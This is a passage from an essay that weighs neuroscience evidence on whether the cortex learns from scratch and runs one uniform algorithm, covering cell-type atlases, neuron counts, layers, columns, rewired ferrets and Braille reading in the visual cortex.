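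People also have innate reactions to things that no brainstem could detect, such as shame at making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits, mostly in the striatum, use the cortex's activity to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Once these circuits have learned which thoughts tend to come before a reaction, those thoughts can help trigger it. Marblestone finds this persuasive but calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

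Although the scheme sounds like the discredited "triune brain" theory, Byrnes rejects that theory's claim that evolution stacked newer brains on top of a reptilian one. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago, and that fruit flies have them too.

### Counting cell types

Marblestone's main physical evidence for the two subsystems is a count of cell types. Researchers can now measure which genes are active in single cells, group cells with similar activity into clusters, and locate each cluster in the brain. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,998 clusters from about 4.4 million cell nuclei. Diversity was highest in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, followed by the hypothalamus and then the lower brainstem. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and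 spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) reports 5,322 clusters and much the same pattern. The excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and neighbouring areas formed 517 clusters. The corresponding group in the midbrain and hindbrain, which also includes the neurons that release serotonin and dopamine, formed 1,431, although the cortex and its neighbours take up far more space.

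Marblestone reads this as a sign that much of evolution's innovation went into the steering subsystem, because the learning subsystem needs only a generic scaffold and a learning rule, while the steering subsystem needs a lot of specific information about how its species lives. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), two members of the team behind the first atlas similarly argue that the learning subsystem grows by making more copies of the same few cell types, much as engineers enlarge a neural network, and that the steering subsystem grows by adding new types. They thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea of the subsystems, so their agreement is not independent support for it.

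Yao and colleagues caution that some of the clusters they counted may not be true cell types. Clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more closely than those in the cortex do, and a single cortical area contains more clusters than many a small cell group in the brainstem does. Yao and colleagues also explain the pattern without referring to learning from scratch. They suggest that the lower parts of the brain handle survival, are older and have changed little, while the upper parts handle adaptation and have diversified faster.

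Even a perfect count of cell types would reveal little about what the cortex knows at the start, because a cortex with useful innate connections would contain the same cell types as one with random connections. Similarly, an artificial network has the same units before and after training, and only the weights differ. The atlases fit well with a cortex that repeats one basic circuit, and they make it less likely that evolution built the cortex out of thousands of special-purpose parts. To find out what the cortex starts with, researchers have to look at wiring and activity early in life.

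### Who disagrees

Byrnes has found it surprisingly hard to learn what neuroscientists think of his hypothesis, since few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. A veteran neuroscientist told him that the question sounded too much like the nature-versus-nurture debate, which everyone had grown sick of after the 1990s. Byrnes counts Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among his allies, and O'Reilly has explicitly endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch.

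The clearest opponents are evolutionary psychologists such as Cosmides, Tooby and Steven Pinker, who believe the mind has many innate, specialised modules. Byrnes puts Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program in the same camp. If they are right, and if the modules are in the cortex, finding the cortex's learning algorithm will not be enough.

Other researchers describe evolution as a kind of pretraining. They agree that the cortex resembles a machine learning system, but they think it starts life like a pretrained network, with useful abilities that experience then adapts. This would weaken the forecast less than evolved modules would. How much less depends on how many years of ordinary learning the inherited abilities replace, and nobody has a good estimate.

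Byrnes also criticizes researchers who discuss innateness for the brain as a whole, citing Anthony Zador's 2019 critique of pure learning as an example. The criticism is fair. A foal that walks within hours of birth must have innate circuits for walking, but they could all be outside the cortex. Byrnes's division can accommodate quite a few of the usual examples of instinct this way. Evolutionary psychologists could similarly keep most of the instincts they propose by attributing them to the hypothalamus.

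### How far explanatory fit can go

Byrnes is "quite confident" that the cortex learns from scratch, mainly, he says, because the hypothesis explains things so well. Evidence from newborns, uniformity and pattern separation matters less to him. For years he has assumed the hypothesis is true and used it to try to explain one fact after another about brains and behaviour. He reasons that a wrong assumption would have quickly led him to a dead end, but he keeps finding explanations that strike him as elegant.

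The assumption has some value because it rules out easy answers. Byrnes cannot explain shame by positing an innate shame circuit in the cortex. He has to say how the cortex learned to produce the reaction and what signal it learned from, a question most writers on the brain never face.

The assumption that the cortex learns from scratch rules out less than it seems to. If a newborn does something clever, the brainstem may be responsible. If the cortex is clearly responsible, it may have learned the behavior in the womb, and if it learned implausibly fast, its architecture or a signal from the steering subsystem may have helped. When the pallidum stopped fitting, Byrnes reclassified it as a structure that doesn't learn from scratch. That was honest, but it also shows that a structure that doesn't fit can be excluded without counting against the theory. Byrnes also chooses the facts and judges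 the explanations himself, and Hawkins has felt similarly encouraged by a rather different theory.

Learning from scratch explains the evidence well enough to be a serious candidate, but that doesn't justify much confidence that the cortex starts out no better than chance. Successful predictions that could have failed would support the hypothesis more strongly. For example, it implies that nobody will find a cortical circuit that guides behaviour usefully before it has had any activity to learn from, whether from the senses or from the waves that cross the retina before the eyes open.

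## Is the cortex built the same way everywhere?

Mountcastle saw that areas of the cortex look alike and inferred that they work alike. Anatomists have argued for more than forty years about how similar the areas are, and the answer depends on what they count and how closely they look.

### Neurons under a patch of surface

Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, started from an oddity in the monkey brain. The motor area is much thicker than a nearby area that handles touch, yet a narrow strip cut through the full depth of either contains the same number of neurons. To find out how far this held, they took 11 brains from five species and counted every neuron in strips 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick, running from the surface of the cortex down to the nerve fibres beneath it. Their averages per strip were:

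| Species | Motor | Touch | Frontal | Temporal | Parietal | Primary visual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 109 | 112 | 111 | 111 | 105 | 112 |
| Rat | 108 | 107 | 104 | 108 | 105 | 108 |
| Cat | 104 | 107 | 108 | 114 | 111 | 110 |
| Macaque | 110 | 109 | 112 | 110 | 115 | 268 |
| Human | 102 | 104 | 103 | 108 | 104 | 259 |

Apart from the visual cortex of macaques and humans, every figure lies between 102 and 115. Human motor cortex is nearly three times as thick as a mouse's, but its neurons are further apart, so there are no more of them beneath the same area of surface. Rockel and colleagues concluded that evolution enlarged the cortex by adding units of the same kind side by side, and that areas do different jobs because they have different connections.

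Primate visual cortex is a large exception, with about 2.5 times as many neurons per strip as anywhere else. Five other primates, from the marmoset to the chimpanzee, had a similar excess. Rockel and colleagues suspected that other specialised areas, such as Broca's area, which people need for speech, might also be exceptions, but they did not count neurons there.

The researchers were careful, although people tend to recheck numbers that surprise them. Their first counts for human visual cortex were lower than those for other primates, so they restained the slides and got a figure nearly as high as the others. They were probably right to, because the small cells had taken up too little stain the first time.

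Other researchers disputed the result for three decades. Carlo and Stevens then repeated the work in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (2013) and confirmed the original figures. They used modern stereology, which samples tissue in three dimensions to avoid overcounting larger cells.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory dissolves tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counts samples of it, which gives an average for a large piece of cortex instead of a figure for one thin strip. In *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (2008), Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues disputed that the number of neurons under a given area of cortex is constant. The online encyclopedia Citizendium summarises their finding as a roughly three-fold variation among primates. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) reports a wider range, with 122,998 neurons under each square millimetre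 of cortex in a squirrel monkey, 80,064 in humans and 10,752 in an elephant.

Rockel and colleagues did not study elephants. Their human tissue shrank by about 18% in length during preparation, and correcting for that gives roughly 93,000 neurons per square millimetre outside the visual cortex, not far from 80,064. The number of neurons per square millimetre is not constant across mammals, but an AI forecast requires uniformity only in the human cortex.

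The more relevant figure is in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* (2013), which reports that the neuron count varies three- to four-fold within the human cortex. Part of this variation is the known exception of the visual cortex, since the highest counts are at the back of the head, where the visual areas are. If the primary visual cortex accounts for a factor of 2.5, the rest of the cortex varies by a factor of perhaps 1.2 to 1.6. *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex* (Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay, 2012) found that the count rises steadily from the front of the brain to the back in seven primate species. Rockel's averages were precise enough that they should have shown a difference of a fifth between areas, but they didn't. So the two methods disagree, and the 2013 replication of Rockel's result used the same kind of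 local sampling that the critics object to.

The disagreement over neuron counts matters little to whether the whole cortex uses one learning algorithm. An engineer can double the number of units in a layer of an artificial network and train it by the same rule as before, and two patches of cortex with 110 neurons each could be wired differently.

### Layers

Layer 4 is a better place to look for a difference in kind. Some areas have no visible layer 4, including the primary motor cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, which is on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. Layer 4 is an entry point for signals, so an area without it would seem to need a different circuit.

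Advocates of uniformity answer that the layers change gradually across the cortex. García Cabezas (2019), in *The Structural Model*, describes gradients along which the layers become more numerous and more distinct. Sancha-Velasco, Uceda-Heras and García-Cabezas (2023), in *Cortical type*, divide this progression into seven steps. It begins with simple three-layered tissue in places like the hippocampus, passes through areas where layer 4 is missing or faint, and ends at the primary sensory areas, where the layers are sharpest. Advocates argue that if the simplest and most elaborate cortex ran different algorithms, there should be a border between them, but anatomists find a gradual change.

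This argument may prove too much. The gradual change continues all the way to the hippocampus, whose circuit is quite unlike that of the visual cortex and whose main job, forming memories of events, seems different as well. Someone who takes gradual change as evidence of a single algorithm should accept that the hippocampus runs it too. Byrnes does group the hippocampus with the cortex, but because both learn from scratch, not because they share an algorithm.

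Rockel and colleagues proposed that the layers differ between areas because the areas' connections differ. Layer 4 is dense where many fibres arrive from the thalamus. Layer 3, where most fibres to other parts of the cortex start, is more prominent and has larger cells in areas that send out many of these fibres. On this view, the layers vary with how heavily an area is connected to the rest of the brain, but the underlying local circuit is the same.

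The gradient may also affect learning. In macaques, as Sancha-Velasco and colleagues recount, substances and cells that restrain changes in synapses are more plentiful in areas with elaborate layers, while an enzyme that promotes such changes is more plentiful in simpler areas. This roughly resembles a learning rate that genes set high in some areas and low in others. The evidence from people is weaker. Sancha-Velasco and colleagues checked a set of genes in the temporal lobe, using data from six donors, and most showed no significant difference between areas, though some did vary in the predicted direction.

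The cortex also varies along more than one slope. In *The regional variation of laminar thickness in the human isocortex*, Saberi, Paquola and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's thickness relative to the whole, using an extremely detailed scan of the sliced brain of a 65-year-old man and leaving out areas without a clear layer 4. Deep layers were relatively thick at the side of the frontal lobe, and upper layers towards the back of the head. This single axis accounted for about 28% of the variation. It did not line up with the seven-step series, so an area's place on one slope doesn't reveal its place on the other.

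Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct gradients of cortical architecture capture visual representations and behavior*, looked for gradients in the structure of the visual cortex in living people, using brain scans from three large projects that cover ages 5 to 100. They measured the cortex's thickness and a signal that reflects its myelin. One gradient spread smoothly outwards from the primary visual cortex, and it predicted quite well how large a patch of the visual field each spot responds to. A second gradient rose and fell over short distances, and a computer program told visual areas apart much better when it had both gradients. The second gradient also had a low point in the front of the temporal lobe, where nobody had described a visual map. They scanned 21 more people and found a cluster of maps there.

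This is good evidence that much of the variation between areas follows regular patterns, as advocates of a simple cortical algorithm need it to. But even the visual areas take several numbers to describe.

### Types of cell

Sorting cells by their active genes, as in the mouse atlases, allows a far more detailed comparison than counting cell bodies under a microscope. Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, sampled more than 1.1 million cell nuclei from eight areas of cortex in five donors. These included the primary visual, auditory, touch and motor areas, and parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes that deal with planning and language.

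"Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization" (2023) reports the same 24 broad classes of cell in every area sampled. The excitatory neurons typical of layer 4 were present even in the motor and cingulate areas, where no layer 4 is visible under a microscope. The seemingly missing layer is therefore a thin scattering of cells, which weakens the case that those areas have a different circuit.

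The proportions differed greatly between areas, however. The layer 4 type made up 3% of excitatory neurons in one area and 30% in another. A rarer type in layer 5, which sends signals to lower parts of the brain, ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Most areas had two excitatory neurons for every inhibitory one, but the primary visual cortex had 4.5.

When Jorstad and colleagues divided the cells more finely, into 153 types, most types still occurred in every area. The primary visual cortex was again unusual. Seven of its eight layer 4 types were specific to it, and it also had its own inhibitory types. This surprised the researchers because studies in mice had found that areas share their inhibitory neurons. In total, 92 of the 153 types were unusually common or rare there, compared with a median of 17 across the areas. Jorstad and colleagues concluded that the cortex has both a standard and a non-standard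 architecture, depending on how finely one divides the cells.

Two details favour uniformity. First, areas resembled their neighbours more than areas with similar jobs. Neurons from the motor and touch areas, which lie side by side, were hard to tell apart despite their different functions, and excitatory neurons became steadily less alike with distance across the cortex. This looks more like a chemical gradient left over from development than a set of circuits that evolved separately for their tasks. Second, the area with the most unusual cells has a function that humans share with many animals. The areas sampled for language and planning were much closer to the common pattern, which supports the hope that human-level thought needs no special machinery. However, the sample covered only five donors and eight of about 180 areas, and it did not include Broca's area.

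Marmosets, which are small South American monkeys, show a similar pattern. Krienen, Levandowski and colleagues (2023), in *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities*, sampled eight regions of the cortex and found that they generally shared the same cell types, in different proportions. The two main exceptions were an excitatory type in the visual cortex and an inhibitory type concentrated in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Mice do not have this inhibitory type in the same arrangement.

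Krienen and colleagues then mapped 377,554 inhibitory neurons in the cortex of one marmoset. These made up 3% of all cells in part of the cingulate cortex and 17% in the insula, a fold at the side of the brain. In mice, the areas involved in higher functions have a high ratio of one common kind of inhibitory neuron to another. Some of the marmoset's higher areas followed this pattern, but the areas on the side of its prefrontal cortex, which have expanded greatly in primates, did not, and one had the lowest ratio of all. So a researcher who worked out the settings of a mouse's frontal cortex could not simply apply them to a monkey's, let alone a person's.

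### A rhythm in the layers

Cell surveys show what the cortex is made of, but not whether it behaves the same way everywhere. In *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power across the primate cortex*, Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024) looked for a shared pattern of activity. They pushed thin probes, each with 16 to 32 contacts, through the full depth of the cortex in five macaques and recorded the combined electrical activity near each contact. In 14 areas, fast rhythms of 50 to 150 cycles a second were strongest in the upper layers, and slower ones of 10 to 30 cycles were strongest in the deep layers. The strengths of the two rhythms crossed over in or near layer 4. To check the depths, the team made tiny marks in the tissue with some of the probes and later located them under a microscope.

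Mendoza-Halliday and colleagues identified the pattern in 61% of the 810 recordings in the main dataset by eye, in 64% with an automatic method, and in 81% with a version of that method that could adjust which frequencies it compared. The pattern mostly vanished when they shuffled the order of the contacts, so it was not simply an artefact of the search. Recordings from the same area resembled each other more than recordings from different areas, though the differences between areas were small.

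Mackey and colleagues, who had recorded from two hearing areas and one visual area, disagreed that the pattern was ubiquitous. They also doubted that the automatic method located layers better than the standard technique, which looks for the first inflow of current after a sight or sound. They pointed out that a method free to search many frequency bands can find patterns by accident.

The original team and two other laboratories replied in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies* (Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues, 2025). They found the pattern by eye in 42 of 64 of the critics' recordings (66%). After they revised the automatic method to guard against accidental matches, it found the pattern in 78% of the critics' recordings and 80% of their own. They also objected that the critics had judged the standard technique's accuracy by the technique itself, without checking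 it against the tissue.

The reply is fairly convincing about the average pattern. But two groups looked at the same 64 recordings and disagreed about whether the pattern was there, which suggests that the answer depends a lot on what counts as a match. A third of the recordings don't show the pattern by eye, so "ubiquitous" seems too strong.

Even a perfectly reliable rhythm would be modest evidence for a single algorithm. Upper and deep layers are active at different speeds across much of the primate cortex, but this might follow from the similar arrangement of cells that anatomists already knew about. Humans and marmosets had much the same rhythm pattern as macaques, but mice matched less well. That is awkward for Hawkins, who uses dogs and rats to argue that the extra layers in primate visual cortex are optional. Either mice may use a somewhat different algorithm, or the rhythm is not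 a good sign of which algorithm the cortex uses.

### Is the column a real unit?

Mountcastle and Hawkins both describe the cortex as a collection of columns, but the evidence for columns is weaker than the evidence for layers. In a 2005 review, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams called the column "a structure without a function". Their main example is the ocular dominance column, a strip of the primary visual cortex whose neurons favour one eye. Some species of monkey have these strips and others don't. How distinct the strips are varies between animals of the same species, and even within one animal's visual cortex. Horton and Adams found no visual ability that depends on them.

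Neuron counts also provide no evidence that ocular dominance columns matter much. Rockel and colleagues noted that squirrel monkeys have as many neurons per strip of visual cortex as macaques do, even though nobody at the time had managed to stain ocular dominance columns in a squirrel monkey.

A smaller candidate is the minicolumn, a thin chain of connected neurons running up through the layers. Wallace, Zobay and colleagues (2022), in *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex*, looked for minicolumns in that region in nine species by staining the long bundles of fibres that mark them. They found them in humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and guinea pigs. Rats, mice, ferrets, pigs and hedgehogs had only shorter bundles, confined to one or two layers. Gorillas and chimpanzees had more than 1,200 minicolumns per square millimetre, against 314 to 422 in humans. If the minicolumn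 carries the cortical algorithm, it is strange that a rat's visual cortex works without it and that a chimpanzee's has minicolumns at three times the human density.

Wallace and colleagues also point out that the neurons themselves differ between areas. In macaques and marmosets, the branches that receive signals on certain layer 3 neurons are small and simple in the primary visual cortex, and are larger, more complex and more densely covered with synapses in areas further forward. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the cortex is built from a standard unit with standard parts.

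Still, the cortex could be uniform without being made of columns. A convolutional network checks a whole picture for the same small patterns without dividing it into tiles. In the same way, one rule for local wiring could apply across a continuous sheet. Unclear borders between columns are a bigger problem for Hawkins than for Byrnes, because in Hawkins's theory the columns vote, and it is hard to count the voters without knowing where each column ends.

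Horton and Adams drew the broader conclusion that understanding the cortex would require a painstaking description of the circuits and responses in each area. If true, this would also weaken Byrnes's argument. But the failure of columns doesn't establish that conclusion, because ruling out columns leaves other candidates for the common element, such as the layers, the shared cell classes and the rules by which synapses change.

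### Settings or different circuits?

Both sides now agree that every area sampled has nearly the same broad classes of cell arranged in a similar order by depth, that the proportions vary widely, and that the primary visual cortex of primates is unusual. They disagree about what the variation means. Advocates regard a thick layer 4 or a larger share of inhibitory neurons as a setting, like the learning rate or the number of units in an artificial network. Critics think that a circuit with ten times as many neurons of one type, or with types found nowhere else, is a different circuit and may do a different computation.

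Either description can be stretched to cover almost anything. Setting a connection's strength to zero removes it, so any two circuits can be described as one larger circuit with different settings, given enough settings. The advocates' claim is therefore informative only if the number of settings is small. The proportions of 153 cell types in eight areas come to more than 1,200 numbers, too many to count as simple if each were independent. Many change together from front to back, but nobody has shown that a handful of numbers can reproduce the rest.

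Neither side can win by counting more cells, because a survey of this kind doesn't record which neurons a cell contacts or how its synapses change with experience. The second matters most for a learning algorithm. Suppose that in area a the change in a synapse's strength is

Δw = ηₐ × f(x, y)

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, f is the rule that turns the two into a change, and ηₐ is the area's learning rate. Researchers could take matching pairs of neurons from the visual, motor and prefrontal cortex, drive them with the same patterns of activity, and plot how much each synapse changes. If the curves are scaled copies of one another, f is the same everywhere and only ηₐ differs. That is the advocates' reading. If the prefrontal synapses strengthen under conditions that weaken the visual ones, or respond to a chemical signal that has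 no effect in visual cortex, then f itself differs, and someone would have to work it out again for each area.

The wiring needs a similar test. Researchers could map the connections between cell types in several areas and build a model that predicts them from a few measurements, such as layer thickness and position along the front-to-back axis. They could then try the model on an area that wasn't used to build it. A good prediction would mean that the areas share a plan. If every new area needed new terms in the model, Horton and Adams would look right. A fair test should include areas for language and planning, because the AI forecast mostly depends on them and the primary visual cortex is an acknowledged exception.

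Neither test would settle where the differences come from. If an area's particular mix of cells depends on the signals it receives, a single developmental programme could produce it without the genes specifying each area separately. Researchers can test this by taking those signals away, as they have done by removing the eyes of mice.

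## Can one part of the cortex take over the work of another?

In *Whole-cortex in situ sequencing reveals input-dependent area identity* (2024), Chen, Fischer and colleagues removed both eyes from four one-day-old mice. When the mice were four weeks old, the researchers compared their brains with those of four littermates that still had their eyes. They measured the activity of 104 genes in each cell without taking the tissue apart, so they knew where in the cortex each cell lay. They measured 10.3 million cells in total, including those from a ninth mouse used in a pilot run.

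The team sorted the cortex's excitatory neurons into 70 fine types. Blindness changed the proportions of these types but did not seem to create or eliminate any. In the primary visual cortex, 16 types became more or less common, more than in any other area, and the mix became more like that of neighbouring areas. Even so, a program that identified areas from the mix of types in small blocks of cortex recognised the primary visual cortex as reliably in the blind mice as in the sighted ones.

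So signals from the eyes sharpen a difference between areas that mostly arises without them. The fibres from the thalamus seem to matter more. In an earlier experiment, researchers genetically removed those fibres, and the distinction between primary and secondary visual areas disappeared. The result fits Mountcastle's view that an area's connections make it what it is, although genes that pattern the cortex before birth may also contribute. It also means that input causes some of the differences anatomists have catalogued between areas.

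To learn what an area is capable of, researchers have to send it the signals that normally go to a different one.

### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Ferrets are born so early in their development that fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the layers of the cortex. In 1988 Mriganka Sur of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and his colleagues took advantage of this by cutting off the usual input to the part of the thalamus that handles sound in newborn ferrets. Fibres from the eyes grew into that part instead. The researchers did not touch the cortex or its connections with the thalamus. As the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex received signals from the eyes along the route that normally carries sound.

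In normal primary visual cortex, most neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle, and neurons with similar preferences sit together. The preferred angle changes gradually across the surface, and all the angles meet at points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for the same arrangement in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets and compared it with the visual cortex of three normal ones. The rewired cortex was tuned to angles as sharply as the visual cortex, but its map was less regular and had only 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, against 4.5. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the visual patterns.

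The wiring within the area had changed too. After a tracer dye was injected at one spot, the cells connected to that spot formed about 12 patches in both normal visual cortex and rewired auditory cortex, but only about four in normal auditory cortex. The patches tended to be larger in rewired cortex than in visual cortex. Roe had already found, in *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, that individual cells in the rewired cortex resembled those in visual cortex, with much the same proportions of each kind of response.

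None of this establishes that the animals could see with their auditory cortex, because ferrets can't report whether they experience a flash as a light or a sound. Laurie von Melchner, working with Sarah Pallas and Sur, tested this by rewiring only one side of the brain. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), the researchers trained ferrets to go left when they saw a light with the normal side of the brain and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed lights that only the rewired side could register. The ferrets went left, so they treated the signal as a light although it arrived through auditory cortex.

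In one such ferret, destroying the normal visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex mostly stopped the animal from responding to lights on that side, but it still responded to sounds. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) reject nearly every claim that one area has taken over another's work, but they call this a powerful demonstration that the rewired area guided visual behaviour.

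The ferrets' vision was poor, though. They could tell apart striped patterns of different fineness, but they needed coarser stripes than normal ferrets do. The tests did not establish that they could recognise an object. Sur was also cautious about the medical implications. Bioprocess Online (2000) quotes him as saying that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

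In 1988 Sur's team suggested that the primary sensory areas perform "certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". This is Mountcastle's hypothesis limited to the areas where sensory input first reaches the cortex. The limit matters because the primary visual and auditory areas are already alike, which makes it easier for one to take over the other's work. Both receive dense input from the thalamus in layer 4 and arrange it in an orderly map, and in the mouse study they fell into the same group by their mix of cells.

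The ferret experiments also don't fully rule out the possibility that patches of cortex resemble stem cells, with built-in responses that incoming signals select. Ferrets have eyes, so evolution could have given every patch of their cortex a routine for handling visual input. The irregular map is slight evidence against this, because a built-in visual routine might be expected to produce a normal map. But such a routine could also produce an irregular map if it ran in unsuitable tissue.

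### Moving the tissue instead

In 1991 Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary transplanted pieces of visual cortex from rat fetuses into the touch cortex of newborn rats. A rat's touch cortex normally contains clusters of cells in layer 4 called barrels, one for each large whisker. The fibres from the thalamus that normally supply touch cortex grew into the grafts, and the grafts developed barrels.

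The result supports the ferret work from the opposite direction, since visual tissue took on a structure that visual cortex never normally has. It is weaker evidence about the algorithm, because the fibres from the thalamus arrive already sorted by whisker and the graft may only have followed their pattern. The evidence was also anatomical, so it doesn't show whether the grafts processed touch as normal touch cortex does.

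### Reading with the visual cortex

Blind people who read Braille are a better test of the stem-cell objection. Braille dates from the nineteenth century, too recently for the brain to have evolved a routine for reading it. If the visual cortex does part of the reading, it has learned to do something new.

Sadato (1998) describes brain scans in which the primary visual cortex of blind people became active as they read Braille. Because this activity might be a side effect, researchers have also disrupted the area with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the scalp briefly disturbs the tissue beneath it. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues asked people who had been blind from an early age to identify Braille or raised Roman letters by touch. Stimulation over the visual cortex, at the back of the head, caused more errors with both and doubled their Braille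 errors compared with a dummy condition. It did not affect sighted people's touch.

*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* lists similar disruption of sound localisation and verbal memory in people who lost their sight early. In *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008), single TMS pulses made some blind volunteers feel touches on their fingers, while sighted volunteers reported only flashes of light. Hamilton, Keenan and colleagues (2000), in *Alexia for Braille Following Bilateral Occipital Stroke in an Early Blind Woman*, describe a proficient Braille reader who was blind from birth. After a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides, she could no longer read Braille, although her sense of touch seemed otherwise unchanged.

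That last detail suggests that her visual cortex had not become touch cortex, and may instead have been doing something closer to recognising letters or words. Makin and Krakauer note that in the 1997 experiment, stimulating the visual cortex did more harm than stimulating the touch area for the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. They also warn that the effects of repeated magnetic pulses spread beyond the target. Hamilton's case avoids this problem, but it involves only one woman.

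Parts of the visual cortex can respond to touch without being needed to interpret it. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (*In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision Regions of Visual Cortex*) studied a man known as S, who has very poor sight and reads both magnified print and Braille. Parts of his visual cortex respond when Braille characters touch his finger, but the researchers concluded that he does not need them to tell the characters apart.

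Sighted people can recruit visual cortex for Braille too. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* followed 29 adults through a nine-month course. Their visual cortex became more active when they read by touch, including a region that normally responds to written words, and magnetic stimulation of that region made their reading less accurate. *How learning to read Braille in visual and tactile domains* reports that activity in part of the visual cortex increased within a week of starting to learn, and that the increase persisted after a three-month break. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* reports that wearing a blindfold for several days can make the visual cortex respond to touch, and that the effect soon disappears once the blindfold comes off.

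New long-range fibres are unlikely to grow that fast. The visual cortex probably already receives some signals from touch, and training or darkness strengthens their effect.

### Makin and Krakauer's objection

Makin and Krakauer base their general argument on this idea. They count a cortical area as reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation that it does not perform in a normal brain, and thereby contributes something new to behaviour. They say that the best-known cases do not meet all of these conditions. They argue that what looks like a takeover is usually an existing weak response that grew stronger when the dominant one disappeared.

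They blame part of the confusion on how researchers draw maps, which often label each spot of cortex by whichever input drives it most strongly. Suppose a spot responds to the index finger with a strength of 10 and to the middle finger with a strength of 8. The map assigns it to the index finger. If someone numbs the index finger, the new map assigns the spot to the middle finger, even though the response to that finger is still 8. Researchers saw this sort of expansion when they scanned volunteers with a numbed index finger. When they went back to the scans from before the injection and left the index finger out of the comparison, they got practically the same map.

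Deaf cats provide evidence that changes in the cortex follow its existing layout. Cats that are deaf from birth are better than hearing cats at noticing movement and at locating things far out to the side. In a study of three deaf and three hearing cats, researchers temporarily shut down patches of auditory cortex by cooling them. Cooling an area that normally helps to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating things by sight, and cooling another area removed their advantage in noticing movement. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect their vision. The area that normally helps to locate sounds was therefore doing much the same job in deaf cats, but for vision.

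Makin and Krakauer find the same pattern in blind people. A region of visual cortex that responds to pictures of bodies in sighted people responds in blind people when they feel models of hands. They also cite children as old as 12 who gained sight when surgeons removed dense cataracts present from birth. The children could see something immediately, and some optical illusions fooled them, which would be surprising if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. However, the children may have had some vision before surgery. Makin and Krakauer respond to this objection with a study of fish whose visual circuits formed without early activity, but fish have no cortex of this kind, so the study is weak evidence about humans.

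The objection is strong against the idea that areas switch from one computation to another. It is weaker against cortical uniformity, because if every area runs the same algorithm, no area needs to switch. Makin and Krakauer explain the ferret results by saying that auditory cortex applied a generic computation to an unfamiliar input. Advocates of uniformity could accept almost all of this explanation, but would disagree about how generic the computation is. Makin and Krakauer suspect that it depends on features that the primary sensory areas share and that areas such as the prefrontal cortex lack.

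Primary auditory cortex contributed nothing to vision in the deaf cats, but it guided vision in the ferrets, whose auditory thalamus received fibres from the eyes. The comparison is rough because the species and ages differ, but it suggests that the tissue can handle sight and lacks the necessary connection in a deaf animal. If so, much of the stability that Makin and Krakauer describe may come from long-range wiring, which Byrnes already accepts that genes can determine.

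Their argument is a bigger problem for the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. They think the cortex already has the necessary representations before an injury, and that plasticity only adjusts them. But most of their examples are adults or older children, who have had years to learn. An area that locates sounds in a hearing adult cat could have learned to do so from its connections and experience, and the same connections could have led it to locate things by sight in a deaf cat.

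### Replies from blindness research

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's conditions as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. But they doubt that the strengthening of existing inputs can explain everything that happens in the visual cortex of people blind from birth. Parts of it respond to language and mathematics, which are not visual tasks done through another sense. Some parts respond more to meaningful words and to sentences with complicated grammar, and people with stronger responses do better on tests of grammar. Other parts respond to mathematical problems, more so when the problems are harder.

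Some causal evidence supports this as well. When researchers gave blind people a noun and asked for a suitable verb, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex increased their errors, especially errors of meaning. The same pulses had no such effect on sighted people.

Makin and Krakauer think the experiments on higher functions are full of confounds, and Xiao and colleagues describe a serious one. One study gave the same blind volunteers several tasks and found that largely the same spots in their visual cortex became more active whenever any of the tasks got harder. The spots may respond to effort in general and not to grammar or arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues reply that comparing hard and easy tasks cannot show whether a spot also does different things in different tasks. They are right, but whether these spots do so remains unknown.

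The age at which a person goes blind also matters. People blind from birth tend to show stronger responses to language and mathematics in visual cortex than people who lost their sight as adults, though later blindness also affects some functions, such as recognising voices. In people blind from birth, the strength of the link between the primary visual cortex and the front of the brain varies more from person to person than it does in sighted people, and each person's pattern is stable over about two years. A general learner that depends on whatever signals reach it might well produce more of this variety than a prewritten response to blindness would.

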